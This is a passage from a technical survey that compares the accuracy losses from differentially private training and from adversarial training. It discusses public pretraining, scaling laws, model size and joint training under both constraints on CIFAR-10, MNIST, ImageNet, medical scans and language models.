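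When the privacy budget is tight, keeping the pretrained features fixed can give higher accuracy than training every layer. De and colleagues also fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100. At ε = 1, training only the last layer gave 70.3% accuracy, compared with 67.4% for training every layer. At ε = 8, training every layer was better, with 81.8% compared with 77.6%.

### Why the starting point matters so much under privacy

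Pretraining also helps ordinary networks, but usually much less. *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues, 2023) cites a task in which a language model describes the entries of a table and is scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text. Pretraining raised the score from 65.7 to 69.5 without privacy, and from 24.3 to 63.2 with privacy at ε = 8. The second gain is about ten times the first, so a general benefit from knowing more language would not explain it.

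Ganesh and colleagues propose that training has two phases. The loss of a deep network has many valleys, some deeper than others. Early training moves the network into one valley, and later training moves it towards the lowest point there. Near the starting point, the gradient may point only weakly towards the best valley, so privacy noise can easily send the network into a worse one. Pretraining on public data lets the network reach a valley without this noise.

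They prove that this can happen by constructing a loss with two parts. The first has p⁴ parameters, which the learner must set nearly right to reach the good valley. The second has only p parameters and matters only inside the valley. With p public examples alone, the learner reaches the valley but can't estimate the second part well enough. With p² private examples alone, at ε = 1, noise across the p⁴ parameters keeps it out of the valley. Training on the public examples and then the private ones reduces the excess loss to about 1/p. A learner without public examples could do equally well with p⁵ private ones. If p is 10 and we ignore constants, ten public and a hundred private examples give about the same excess loss as 100,000 private ones.

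In this construction, the loss from privacy still comes from a shortage of data, but the shortage is far worse than the convex formula implies. Public data sharply reduce this loss because they replace private data at the stage where noise does the most harm.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 support the two-phase account. Ganesh and colleagues treated 2,000 images as public and divided 200 passes over them between the periods before and after private training. Accuracy was highest when all the passes came before. In another test, without public data, they reduced the noise in either the first or the last pass of private training. At ε = 8, accuracy was 54.0% with less noise in the first pass and 52.0% with less noise in the last. At ε = 1, the difference was within the variation between runs. In convex problems it is better to reduce the noise at the end, so the opposite result at ε = 8 suggests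 that the shape of a deep network's loss function matters.

They also compared speech-recognition networks. A network pretrained on public data and then trained privately ended in the same valley as one trained without privacy on all the data, while a network trained privately from scratch ended in a different valley, more than twice as far away. Part of that distance may be accumulated noise, because the network trained from scratch took 20,000 private steps and the pretrained one took 1,000.

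### Pretraining on images from random processes

Pretraining can give a network good starting weights without using photographs. In *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes*, Tang, Panda and colleagues (2023) pretrained networks on abstract patterns from an image generator with random, untrained weights. The networks learned to produce similar features for a pattern and its cropped or recoloured copies. They then used a small part of the privacy budget to train the last layer and the rest to train the whole network.

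On CIFAR-10, starting from these weights raised accuracy by 12.5 points with the noise for ε = 1, but by only 2.7 points without noise. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 8, the full method raised accuracy from 44.2% to 55.0%, while accuracy without noise rose from 66.7% to 71.7%, so the gap shrank from 22.5 to 16.7 points. The runs without noise still clipped the gradients, so these gaps measure the effect of noise but not of clipping.

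The network may have learned general visual features from the patterns, such as edges and textures, and gained initial weights that make later training faster. But it can't have learned anything about the classes, because the patterns contain no cats or lorries. So a shortage of examples of each class can't explain the whole loss from private training.

### Objections to public pretraining

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, argue that the usual benchmarks make pretraining look too good. Every class in CIFAR-10 is also a class in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet already recognizes cats and aeroplanes, and private training mainly adapts it to smaller pictures. De and colleagues removed all exact and near duplicates of ImageNet images from their pretraining data, but the two datasets still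 show similar things.

The accuracy loss from private training can seem to disappear when the baseline is poorly chosen. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini cite a private ImageNet classifier that reached 86.8% accuracy at ε = 1 after pretraining on 4 billion web images. The best ordinary network trained on ImageNet alone reached at least 86.7%. The two results look similar only because the private network was also trained on billions of extra images.

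Their main objection concerns privacy. The guarantee covers only the records used for fine-tuning, and the network may still reveal its pretraining images. People often put material online without expecting anyone to train a model on it, and others may upload material about them without their knowledge. Even ImageNet includes nudity and photographs of children. Pretraining therefore improves accuracy at the same ε while leaving more people unprotected. Pretraining on patterns generated by random processes avoids this problem because the patterns depict nobody.

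### Pretraining for medical images

Medical scans are a test of whether pretraining still helps when the public images look different from the private ones. Mokhtari and colleagues first classified scans using a large model that had been trained on 2 billion captioned web images and had no medical training. Its AUC was 59.1% on CheXpert but only 50.7% on EyePACS, about the same as guessing, so web pretraining alone gave it almost no ability to grade retinas.

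They also pretrained a Wide-ResNet on ImageNet and fine-tuned all its layers. On EyePACS its AUC was 69.3% at ε = 1, 79.2% at ε = 3 and 80.8% at ε = 8, against 83.6% without privacy. Pretraining reduced the loss from 4.3 to 2.8 points at ε = 8 but increased it from 6.5 to 14.3 points at ε = 1. The loss grew at ε = 1 because pretraining raised the private AUC by 13.9 points and the ordinary AUC by 21.6. The hospital would still prefer the pretrained network, since its private AUC is much higher.

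On CheXpert, pretraining raised the ordinary AUC only slightly, from 87.3% to 87.6%. It raised the private AUC by 1.6 points at ε = 1 and 3.9 points at ε = 8, leaving losses of 9.2 and 5.0 points. A small classifier on fixed features from the large web model had no loss, reaching 82.3% both without privacy and with privacy at ε = 8, but this is more than five points below the fully fine-tuned ordinary network.

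Mokhtari and colleagues conclude that public data help more at larger ε, whereas Tang and colleagues found that a good starting point matters most at small ε. Both may be right, depending on how well the pretrained features suit the private task. If they already suit it, little private learning remains and a small ε is enough. Otherwise, the network has to adapt many of its weights, which a small ε doesn't allow.

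### Unlabelled and generated images in adversarial training

For adversarial training, the best-controlled result on extra data comes from Raghunathan and colleagues' robust self-training experiment, where adding 500,000 unlabelled images reduced the clean-accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 from 7.9 to 4.6 points. With eleven times as many images, the loss would have fallen to 2.4 points if it were proportional to 1/√n, and to less than one point if it were proportional to 1/n. Deep networks need not follow either rate, however, and the extra images were probably less useful than real CIFAR-10 images because a model had predicted their labels.

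Researchers can also generate extra images with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures that resemble its training set. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) finds that better generators increase the benefit of these images. If the generator has learned only from the original training set, its pictures add no independent information about the classes. Any gain would then mean that adversarial training had made poor use of the original images, which would favour the view that training procedures cause the loss.

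The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in *VanillaBench* lose only about two points of ordinary accuracy on average, but this small loss can't be attributed to extra images alone, because the networks also differ in size and training method, and the baselines did not have the same extra data.

### Adversarial fine-tuning of pretrained networks

Ordinary pretraining protects clean accuracy much less in adversarial training than in differentially private training. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them adversarially on smaller datasets at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The table shows their results when they updated all the weights of ViT-B, a vision transformer with 85 million parameters.

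| Dataset | Clean accuracy without adversarial training | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Clean-accuracy loss | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 85.0% | 11.2 points | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.1% | 64.1% | 22.0 points | 22.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 80.9% | 58.8% | 22.1 points | 14.9% |

The networks in both columns had the same pretraining. On CIFAR-10, the pretrained transformer is not clearly better than the small ResNet-18 from the previous section, which was trained adversarially from scratch and had 82.9% clean and 46.7% robust accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because the architectures differ and because the researchers changed the size of the patches the transformer divides an image into, which may have weakened the benefit of pretraining. Even so, these results show no drop in the adversarial loss comparable to the near-disappearance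 of the private loss on ImageNet.

One possible reason is that adversarial training overwrites useful weights. Wang, Ding and Wang's method tests this because it changes very few weights. It first runs one pass of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients. The top 5% account for about two-thirds of the total gradient. The method then updates only those weights and leaves the rest at their pretrained values.

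Clean accuracy was higher when more weights were updated: 81.5% with 1% of the weights, 82.6% with 5% and 85.0% with all of them. Robust accuracy was about 41% each time. If overwriting caused the loss, changing fewer weights should have preserved more clean accuracy. With the TRADES training objective, updating only selected weights did give slightly higher clean accuracy than updating all of them, at 87.0% against 86.2%, but that was still a loss of more than nine points.

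A better explanation is that ordinary pretraining teaches fragile features. Before adversarial training, the pretrained networks had a robust accuracy of 0% on all three datasets. A private learner can keep these features and train only a last layer on top of them. A robust learner has to change them or stop using them, so it loses some of the accuracy they provided. This fits the view that robustness changes what the network learns.

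### The loss that remains when both networks have the extra data

The next table includes only comparisons in which the baseline had the same extra data. The private CIFAR-100 figures compare runs with and without noise.

| Constraint and dataset | Additional data | Loss without it | Loss with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, ImageNet, ε = 8 | 4 billion labelled images | about 37 points | 1.8 points | De and colleagues |
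| Privacy, CIFAR-100, ε = 8 | Patterns from random processes | 22.5 points | 16.7 points | Tang and colleagues |
| Privacy, CheXpert, ε = 1 | ImageNet | 10.4 AUC points | 9.2 AUC points | Mokhtari and colleagues |
| Privacy, CheXpert, ε = 8 | ImageNet | 8.6 AUC points | 5.0 AUC points | Mokhtari and colleagues |
| Privacy, EyePACS, ε = 1 | ImageNet | 6.5 AUC points | 14.3 AUC points | Mokhtari and colleagues |
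| Privacy, EyePACS, ε = 8 | ImageNet | 4.3 AUC points | 2.8 AUC points | Mokhtari and colleagues |
| Robustness, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 500,000 unlabelled images | 7.9 points | 4.6 points | Raghunathan and colleagues |

The ImageNet result is consistent with privacy only making the ordinary target harder to reach. At ε = 8, the loss falls from 37 points to below two when training starts from a network pretrained on public images, so that level of privacy does not make a 37-point loss unavoidable. But the result does not show that enough private data would do the same, because the model learned nearly everything from public images. The first row also compares different networks, a 50-layer one trained from scratch and a much larger pretrained one.

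The long-tail view accounts well for the difference between photographs and scans. A web collection of billions of images contains many rare breeds and odd camera angles but few diseased retinas, so a private network trained on scans still has to learn unusual cases from the sensitive records. But a general shortage of relevant data would produce the same pattern, and nobody in these experiments checked which test images the pretrained networks got wrong.

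It is unclear whether a shortage of data explains the accuracy loss from adversarial training. The loss shrank with more images but stayed well above zero, so a shortage alone could explain it only if the required amount of data were very large. For privacy, De and colleagues used 4 billion extra images, 8,000 times as many as the self-training experiment used for robustness. Their pretraining also had the same objective as the private training that followed, whereas ordinary pretraining has a different objective from adversarial training. A fair comparison would need adversarial training on billions of images and an ordinary baseline trained on the same images.

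## What larger models do to each loss

The explanations also imply different effects of network size. If the excess-risk formula for convex losses applied to deep networks, extra weights would make private training worse, because the formula's privacy term grows with √p for p weights. If private networks lose accuracy because they can't memorize rare examples, size should hardly matter, since privacy limits memorization equally in every network. In adversarial training, extra weights should help if current networks are too small to represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust, but they can't remove the loss if some images are ambiguous within the attack radius.

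### Why researchers expected large private models to fail

With noise multiplier σ, clipping length C and batch size B, the noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient has standard deviation σC/B. The squares of the noise in all p coordinates add up, so the whole noise vector has length about √p · σC/B. The average of the clipped gradients is never longer than C, whatever p is.

In De and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 run, σ was 9.4 and B was 16,384, so the noise on each weight was about 0.00057C. The noise vector would have length 0.57C with a million weights and 5.7C with 100 million, which is nearly six times the longest possible average gradient. De and colleagues list several groups who concluded from this growth in noise that large networks would do badly under DP-SGD. Some of these groups designed small networks or used hand-designed features, and others projected the gradients onto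 fewer dimensions.

Comparing the two lengths can be misleading, because the noise in any single direction is 0.00057C regardless of the number of weights. If an average gradient of length C is spread evenly over 100 million weights, each coordinate is only 0.0001C, well below the noise. If the gradient lies within 100 directions, its component in each is about 0.1C, or 170 times the noise. The noise in the other directions still moves the weights, but it does harm only if the loss changes along those directions.

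### Deeper private networks on CIFAR-10

De and colleagues trained a 40-layer network with about 9 million weights, so the noise at each step was about 1.7 times as long as the longest possible average gradient. The network was still more accurate than the 16-layer one at every privacy budget except the strictest.

| ε | 16 layers | 40 layers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 56.4% | −0.4 |
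| 2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | +1.0 |
| 3 | 69.2% | 70.7% | +1.5 |
| 4 | 71.9% | 73.5% | +1.6 |
| 6 | 77.0% | 78.8% | +1.8 |
| 8 | 79.5% | 81.4% | +1.9 |

The extra depth also raised ordinary training's accuracy by about a point. When each private network is compared with an ordinary network of the same depth, the deeper one loses about a point less accuracy than the shallower one at ε = 8 and about a point and a half more at ε = 1. Depth therefore raised private accuracy at most budgets but hardly changed the loss.

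The effect of depth also depends on the training recipe. In their first experiments at ε = 8, De and colleagues found that networks deeper than 16 layers did worse. To find out why, they trained networks of 16 to 100 layers with a constant noise multiplier until ε reached 64, which is far too large for meaningful privacy, and tracked accuracy throughout. Without random crops and flips, the deeper networks learned more slowly at first, and some overtook the 16-layer network only late in training. When the researchers averaged each image's gradient over 16 randomly cropped and flipped copies, the 40-layer network was already well ahead at ε = 8. Using only one such copy per image did not have this effect. The deeper networks had therefore done worse in the first experiments because they learned too slowly for the limited number of steps, and a better recipe fixed this.

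In private fine-tuning, larger networks did better even at small privacy budgets. On ImageNet at ε = 8, a pretrained network with 50 layers reached 75.4% when only its last layer was trained privately, and one with 200 layers reached 79.9%. Extra layers add no noise in this setup because private training does not update their weights. But De and colleagues also saw accuracy rise with depth when they trained every layer. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, a pretrained network with 28 layers and a width factor of 10 reached 94.8%, while a narrower one with 40 layers reached 93.6%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of width, because the networks also differ in depth and the wider one was already five points better on its pretraining task.

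### Gradients that lie in few directions

In *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain why extra weights may do so little harm. Choose the k directions that best capture the gradient of the average loss, and let G_k be the greatest length that can remain outside them. For convex losses, they prove that the excess training loss under DP-SGD is at most of the order of

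√(k · ln(1/δ)) / (εn) + (a penalty that depends on G_k, G_2k, G_4k and so on)

for n examples and any choice of k. In the first term, k has replaced the number of weights. If G_k falls faster than 1/√k, the best choice of k gives a bound that doesn't depend on p at all. For example, if G_k falls as 1/k, the bound is proportional to 1/(εn)^(2/3). Ten times as much data then reduces it by a factor of 4.6, instead of 10 in the standard formula. The theorem also has a computational price, because it requires a number of steps that grows slightly faster than p once p exceeds n².

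Li and colleagues then looked for this pattern in a real network. They privately fine-tuned about 7 million weights of DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. At ε = 8, accuracy was about 90%, compared with 92% without privacy. They collected the average clipped gradients from 2,000 steps and found the 100 directions in which these varied most. Then they repeated the private training, keeping only the part of each gradient that lay in those directions but still adding noise to all 7 million weights. Accuracy was as high as before, so nearly all the useful signal lay in those 100 directions.

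This experiment is better evidence than the measured spread of the gradients. The strength of the directions fell roughly as k^(−0.6), where k is a direction's rank. If the strengths followed that curve exactly, over 40% of a typical gradient's length would lie outside the top 100 directions, and the remainder would shrink too slowly, as more directions were included, to meet the theorem's condition. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully verified that condition.

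They also studied only fine-tuning, and point out that private training from scratch loses far more accuracy in networks of similar size. But gradients can concentrate in a few directions during training from scratch too. *On Differentially Private Subspace Estimation in a Distribution-Free Setting* (2024) cites evidence that in some deep networks, gradients lie close to a subspace with only as many dimensions as there are classes, which would be ten for CIFAR-10.

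### Scaling laws for private language models

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size, its data and the computation used to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted such a law to seven sizes of BERT, from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. BERT learns to fill in hidden words, and its loss is lower when it gives the correct word a higher probability.

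Their main variable is the noise-batch ratio, the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient. With C = 1, it equals σ/B. They trained the models at 18 different ratios and also without noise. Every run used batches of 1,024 texts and lasted up to 128,000 steps. After smoothing the results, they extended each training curve with the formula L = E + A/T^α, where T is the number of steps and E, A and α are fitted constants. They then interpolated between the measured settings.

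To find the best model for given budgets, McKenna and colleagues list combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps that need the same amount of computation. For each combination, they use a privacy accountant to calculate the noise-batch ratio from ε and the number of people in the dataset, then predict the loss with the fitted function. They assume that batch size affects the loss only through this ratio, and warn that this may underestimate the benefit of large batches.

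With 10²² FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) and text from 100 million people, the best private model has about 10⁸ parameters, whereas the usual scaling laws for ordinary training recommend about 10¹⁰. More typically, the best private model is 10 to 50 times smaller than the ordinary one. The computation saved by using a smaller model is used for larger batches. Ordinary training is most efficient with about 20 tokens (words or word pieces) per parameter, but a good private run with ε between 1 and 10 processes between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter.

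For instance, 10¹⁹ FLOPs can train a 335-million-parameter model for 7,500 steps on batches of 1,295 texts, or a 41-million-parameter model for 5,000 steps on batches of 15,879. The first setup is close to what ordinary scaling laws suggest, but with 10 million people in the dataset it did very badly at most privacy budgets. Its batches are a twelfth as large, so each averaged gradient is much noisier.

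Extra computation eventually stops helping, and the formula that Abadi and colleagues proved for the noise multiplier shows why. The required σ is of the order of (B/n) · √(T · ln(1/δ))/ε. Dividing by B gives a noise-batch ratio of the order of

√(T · ln(1/δ)) / (εn)

in which the batch size has cancelled out. The formula doesn't hold for small batches, where σ changes little and a larger batch really does reduce the noise. Once batches are large, only more people, a looser budget or fewer steps can reduce it. With 100 million people and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues find that the loss stops improving after roughly 10²⁰ FLOPs, at a model size of 114 million parameters. They estimate that the best use of a billion-parameter model would require a billion people, ε of about 10 and 10²³ FLOPs.

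These results are for the loss on predicting hidden words, not classification accuracy, and come from one family of models. The argument about the noise-batch ratio is more general because it depends only on privacy accounting.

### VaultGemma and its ordinary counterpart

*VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) used an improved version of these laws to train a language model with a billion parameters from scratch at ε ≤ 2. Each batch contained about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and training took 100,000 steps, or about 53,000 tokens per parameter. The noise multiplier was 0.61, so the entire noise vector was only about 0.04 times as long as the clipping length, even with a billion coordinates. A large enough batch can evidently outweigh the noise's growth with √p. The final loss was within 1% of the scaling law's prediction.

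The team compared the model with two ordinary models: Gemma 3 1B, which is the same size, and GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and has 1.5 billion parameters. ARC-E consists of easy school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Difference in points | GPT-2 1.5B |
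|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | 51.8 | 71.3 | 19.6 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 22.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 28.5 | 6.0 |

Part of the difference between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B reflects a year or so of general progress, so Gemma 3 1B is not a matched baseline. VaultGemma was trained on the data of the previous generation, Gemma 2, and used an older architecture and training recipe.

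The difference is largest on TriviaQA, where a model has to remember individual facts. This fits the view that private training fails to learn rare examples. However, VaultGemma also beats GPT-2 on TriviaQA while falling behind it on HellaSwag, so privacy doesn't prevent a model from learning facts that appear in many documents. The privacy guarantee allows this because it covers single sequences.

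*Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (January 2026) still cited this model as the first with a billion parameters to be trained privately from scratch. Results from one model can't show whether a larger or smaller one would have lost less accuracy to private training.

### Network size in adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues studied network size when they introduced PGD adversarial training in 2017. On MNIST, a very small network that learned well with ordinary training failed under PGD training and gave every image the same label. On CIFAR-10, they compared a residual network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. Ordinary training gave 92.7% accuracy for the narrow network and 95.2% for the wide one. Adversarial training gave clean accuracies of 79.4% and 87.3%, so the clean-accuracy loss fell from 13.3 to 7.9 points. This evidence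 is unusually direct because they trained each architecture both ways.

Binghui Li and colleagues offered a theoretical reason in 2022. They considered data whose classes are far enough apart for a perfectly accurate and robust classifier to exist. A network of moderate size can fit all the training images robustly. But the number of parameters needed for robustness on new images may grow exponentially with the input dimension, even if a straight line or plane separates the two classes.

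Suppose, for example, that 30 coordinates of each input are either 0 or 1, which gives about a billion combinations, and that each combination has a fixed label chosen at random. Another coordinate is very slightly positive for one class and very slightly negative for the other. An ordinary classifier can read the label from that coordinate with a single weight. With a radius below ½, an attacker can reverse the sign of the tiny coordinate but can't turn one combination into another. A robust classifier therefore exists, but it has to store about a billion labels. Adversarial training discourages a smaller network from using the tiny coordinate, so the network also loses clean accuracy on the combinations it can't store.

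Photographs have far more structure than random labels. Li and colleagues proved that if the data lie on a surface with few dimensions, the network size needed for robustness grows exponentially only with the dimension of that surface. Nobody knows this dimension for photographs well enough to calculate how large a robust network must be. The theory still explains how the classifier that adversarial training aims for could be perfect in principle but require a larger network than any in use.

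Later comparisons show much smaller gains in clean accuracy. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two sizes of vision transformer, ViT-B/2 and ViT-L/2, both trained adversarially for the same number of passes on CIFAR-10 and 50 million generated images.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, used a method called AdvXL to increase the size of the largest robust image networks from about 200 million parameters to a billion, training on more than a billion captioned web images. To limit the computation, they trained first on small images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. They trained their two largest models, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, on the same number of images.

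The table shows what a larger network added in each comparison. The first row gives robust accuracy under PGD, and the others under AutoAttack.

| Networks | Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow to ten times wider (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 79.4% to 87.3% | 43.7% to 45.8% |
| ViT-B/2 to ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.4% to 94.8% | 71.3% to 72.2% |
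| ViT-H/14 to ViT-g/14 (AdvXL) | ImageNet, 4/255 | 83.9% to 83.9% | 69.8% to 71.0% |

The wider network in 2017 improved mainly clean accuracy, whereas the larger network in each of the two recent comparisons improved robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. The early narrow network was probably too small to fit the altered images at all. Once a network can fit them, extra weights seem to add little clean accuracy.

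AdvXL's billion-parameter model beats the most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison by about five points of clean accuracy and nine of robust accuracy. But it was also trained on far more data, so its size doesn't account for the whole gain. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) later applied adversarial training at a similar scale to models that combine images and text, and raised the attack radius to 8/255 in the final stage.

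### Scaling laws for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how size and data interact. They trained Wide-ResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images of varying quality. For images of a given quality, they modelled the test loss as

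L = E + A/p^a + D/n^b

for p parameters and n images, with fitted constants A, D, a and b. The constant E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. L is the TRADES loss, which combines errors on clean and attacked images, so the law doesn't predict clean accuracy separately.

As computation increases, the best network size and number of images grow at nearly the same rate, provided the images are high quality. With a hundred times as much computation, the network should be about nine times as large and the dataset about eleven times as large. Ordinary language models follow almost the same rule. When the generated images were poor, extra images helped less, and the best use of computation shifted towards larger networks.

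Earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their computing budgets. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation as the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters, to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images. It raised robust accuracy by about one point, to 71.6%, with a clean accuracy of 93.1%. Their best network was larger, learned from 500 million images and used much more computation. It reached 73.7% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy, gains of 2.1 and 0.6 points over the smaller network.

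The fitted law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. The largest run in the study used a little over 10²¹ FLOPs, so the prediction extends the curve by almost nine orders of magnitude. The limit is therefore a rough estimate, and it applies to one training method and one family of networks.

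### Attacked images that no longer show their label

Bartoldson and colleagues then tested whether anyone could correctly classify the remaining 10% of images. They took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified after AutoAttack altered them, and showed the altered versions to three members of their team and to GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model. The people correctly classified about 64% of the altered images on average, and about 25 percentage points more of the unaltered ones.

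The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people labeled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the whole test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network because the altered image now clearly showed something else. The rest were too ambiguous to recognize. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

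If people correctly classify every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set is 90.5%, very close to the predicted limit. The agreement could be a coincidence, since only three people took part, all from the research team. The attacks were designed to fool the network, and attacks designed to fool people might lower their score further.

The finding weakens the argument that a perfect robust classifier must exist because CIFAR-10 images of different classes lie far apart. Those distances are between existing photographs, but an altered photograph of a horse can look like another animal even if no photograph of that animal in the dataset is close to it. A perfect robust classifier has to be right about every possible image within the radius, which now looks impossible for several per cent of the test set.

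Invalid images, which an attack has changed so much that their original labels no longer fit, can also lower clean accuracy if they appear in training. Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary signs that they do. A network trained to label a picture of a dog "horse" learns something false about dogs, and more parameters would only help it learn the false label more precisely. This part of the loss would come from the training objective itself, which fits the view that robustness changes the target. A smaller attack radius or a rule for discarding invalid images might reduce it.

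### Size at fixed data and at fixed compute

With the dataset fixed, larger networks have affected the two losses differently. In private training on CIFAR-10, going from 16 to 40 layers changed the loss by only about a point, and whether it rose or fell depended on ε. McKenna and colleagues find that, at a modest privacy budget, enlarging a private language model eventually stops helping, even with unlimited computation. An ordinary model trained on the same data can usually benefit from more parameters, so the gap between the two should widen with size until the ordinary model also runs short of data. In adversarial training, the loss fell by more than five points when Mądry and colleagues widened a network that had been too small. Recent models have even higher clean accuracy, but we can't tell how much of the remaining loss extra parameters remove, because we don't have ordinary networks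 of the same sizes trained on the same images.

The difference is clearer at fixed compute. Robust networks should grow along with their data, much as ordinary ones do, while private training works best with a much smaller model and very large batches. The largest network is not always the best choice for either method. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on robust transformers, the larger network took about three times as long per training step. When they trained the smaller one for three times as many passes, it reached 94.9% clean and 72.5% robust accuracy, both slightly better than the larger network's results for about the same computing time.

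The √p in the convex formula is thus too pessimistic for deep networks, but the noise it describes still determines how large a private model is worth training. A shortage of data explains this well, because with more people in the dataset, a larger model becomes worth training at the same ε. Adversarial training has no comparable noise. A small network can't fit the altered images, and a large one still has to train on images whose labels the attack has made wrong.

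## What happens when one network is trained under both constraints

If private and adversarial training lowered accuracy for the same reason, a network trained under both constraints should lose less accuracy than the sum of the two separate losses, because many of the same test images would be counted in both. A private network should also resist attacks better than an ordinary one, and an adversarially trained network should reveal less about its training images. The first prediction need not hold if the shared reason is a shortage of data, because two constraints that each require more examples may require far more together.

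### Four matched networks on MNIST

In *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022) trained the same three-layer convolutional network on MNIST in four ways. The private versions had ε = 3.8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The adversarially trained versions used 40-step PGD attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean-accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|
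| Ordinary | 99.03% | – |
| Adversarial | 99.20% | −0.17 points |
| Private | 96.10% | 2.93 points |
| Both | 94.43% | 4.60 points |

The joint loss of 4.60 points is well above the 2.76 points that the two separate losses add up to. Adversarial training slightly raised the ordinary network's accuracy but lowered the private network's by 1.67 points. The joint loss is also larger than expected when the effects are multiplied instead of added. If each method multiplied the error rate by a fixed factor, the joint network would misclassify about 3.2% of the test images, but it misclassified 5.6%.

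The losses therefore compound on MNIST instead of overlapping. However, Hayes and colleagues give only one figure for each method, and MNIST is the dataset on which adversarial training lowers clean accuracy least. They also trained four CIFAR-10 networks, at ε = 8 and a radius of 8/255, but plot only the networks' loss and robust accuracy. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy less in the private networks than in the ordinary ones, and the difference was larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

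### A comparison on CIFAR-10 that depends on tuning

In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, Bu and Zhang (2022) trained a linear classifier on fixed features from SimCLRv2, a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 94.55% clean accuracy, and adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 gave 93.42%, which is 1.13 points lower.

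| ε | Clean accuracy, private | Clean accuracy, both | Sum of the separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.87% | 90.46% | 2.81 points | 4.09 points |
| 4 | 93.41% | 91.12% | 2.27 points | 3.43 points |
| 8 | 93.64% | 91.70% | 2.04 points | 2.85 points |

The joint loss is again larger than the sum of the separate losses, but the tuning could explain this. Bu and Zhang chose the learning rate and clipping length of the adversarially trained classifiers for high robust accuracy, and used settings that favour clean accuracy for the others. They also report classifiers trained without attacks but tuned for robust accuracy. With this tuning, the ordinary classifier has a clean accuracy of 94.29% and the private one at ε = 2 has 89.69%, which is lower than the 90.46% of the classifier trained under both constraints. Measured against these classifiers, the separate losses add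 up to 5.47 points and the joint loss is 3.83, so the losses overlap. This experiment therefore can't settle whether the joint loss is larger or smaller than the sum.

### What theory predicts for logistic regression

Hayes and colleagues also derived bounds on the loss for logistic regression. Their data have d dimensions, and a linear classifier can separate the two classes with margin γ, meaning that every input lies at least γ from the boundary. The attacker has an ℓ2 radius r, and private training adds noise of standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the gradient. After t steps with a small learning rate η, the training loss is at most roughly

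(1/(ηt)) · [ (log t / (γ − r))² + (1 + r)² + dσ² ] + ηdσ²

Setting r = 0 gives the bound without attacks, and setting σ = 0 gives the bound without privacy. The attack affects the bound mainly through its size relative to the margin. If r is half of γ, the first term in the brackets is four times as large as without an attack. More steps eventually shrink everything in the brackets but not the last term, which is about 0.06 in 10 dimensions and 6.25 in 1,000 when η = 0.1 and σ = 0.25.

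In this formula, privacy and robustness contribute almost separately. The full version subtracts a small product of the two, so the bounds don't predict that the losses compound. Hayes and colleagues nevertheless say the gap between robust and ordinary training grows with d under privacy, which is hard to reconcile with the negative term. They stress that they do not claim the bounds are tight. The robust bounds cover the loss on attacked inputs, so they don't directly predict clean accuracy.

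Their second argument proposes an effect that both methods share. Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move, and solutions with high curvature often generalize worse. For adversarially trained logistic regression with best weights w, the curvature is zero along w and

r / (2‖w‖)

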